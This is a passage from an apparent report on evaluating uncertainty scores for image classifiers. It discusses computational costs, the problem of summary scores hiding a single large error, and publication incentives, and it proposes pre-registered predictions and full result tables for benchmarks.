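Most of the report requires little computation. Results for separate error types, overlap and fixed thresholds use scores that the researchers have already computed, and tests on altered images need no new training. Tests that change the training data require much more computation. To test seven training-set sizes on one dataset, with five repeats and ten networks per ensemble, de Jong and colleagues trained 350 networks. Using smaller sets saved little, because the networks trained on them for proportionally more rounds. A developer needs these tests only to support a claim about the source of uncertainty.

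Researchers may find it too hard to compare methods across thirty numbers, and Jaeger and colleagues have good reason to ask for a single standardized score. The report can lead with one, such as AUGRC or the cost for the stated use, as long as it also includes the results that explain that score. De Jong and colleagues also provide a summary number, the average distance from their four expected results. For the ImageNet ensemble, three of the four distances are below 0.03 and the other is 0.947, but the average of 0.25 looks like a moderate error on all four.

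The lack of a winner is a harder problem, because claiming "state of the art" helps a paper get published and cited. A developer can still make a strong claim from the specimen report, for example that the distance score catches 25 percentage points more of the classifier's mistakes on images from the new camera than the softmax baseline does. But the claim also has to say how many correct predictions the score flags, which makes it a less attractive headline. Developers also have an incentive to write the prediction after seeing the results. Benchmark organizers could address both problems by requiring a dated prediction before they release the test labels and by publishing the full table for every method submitted.
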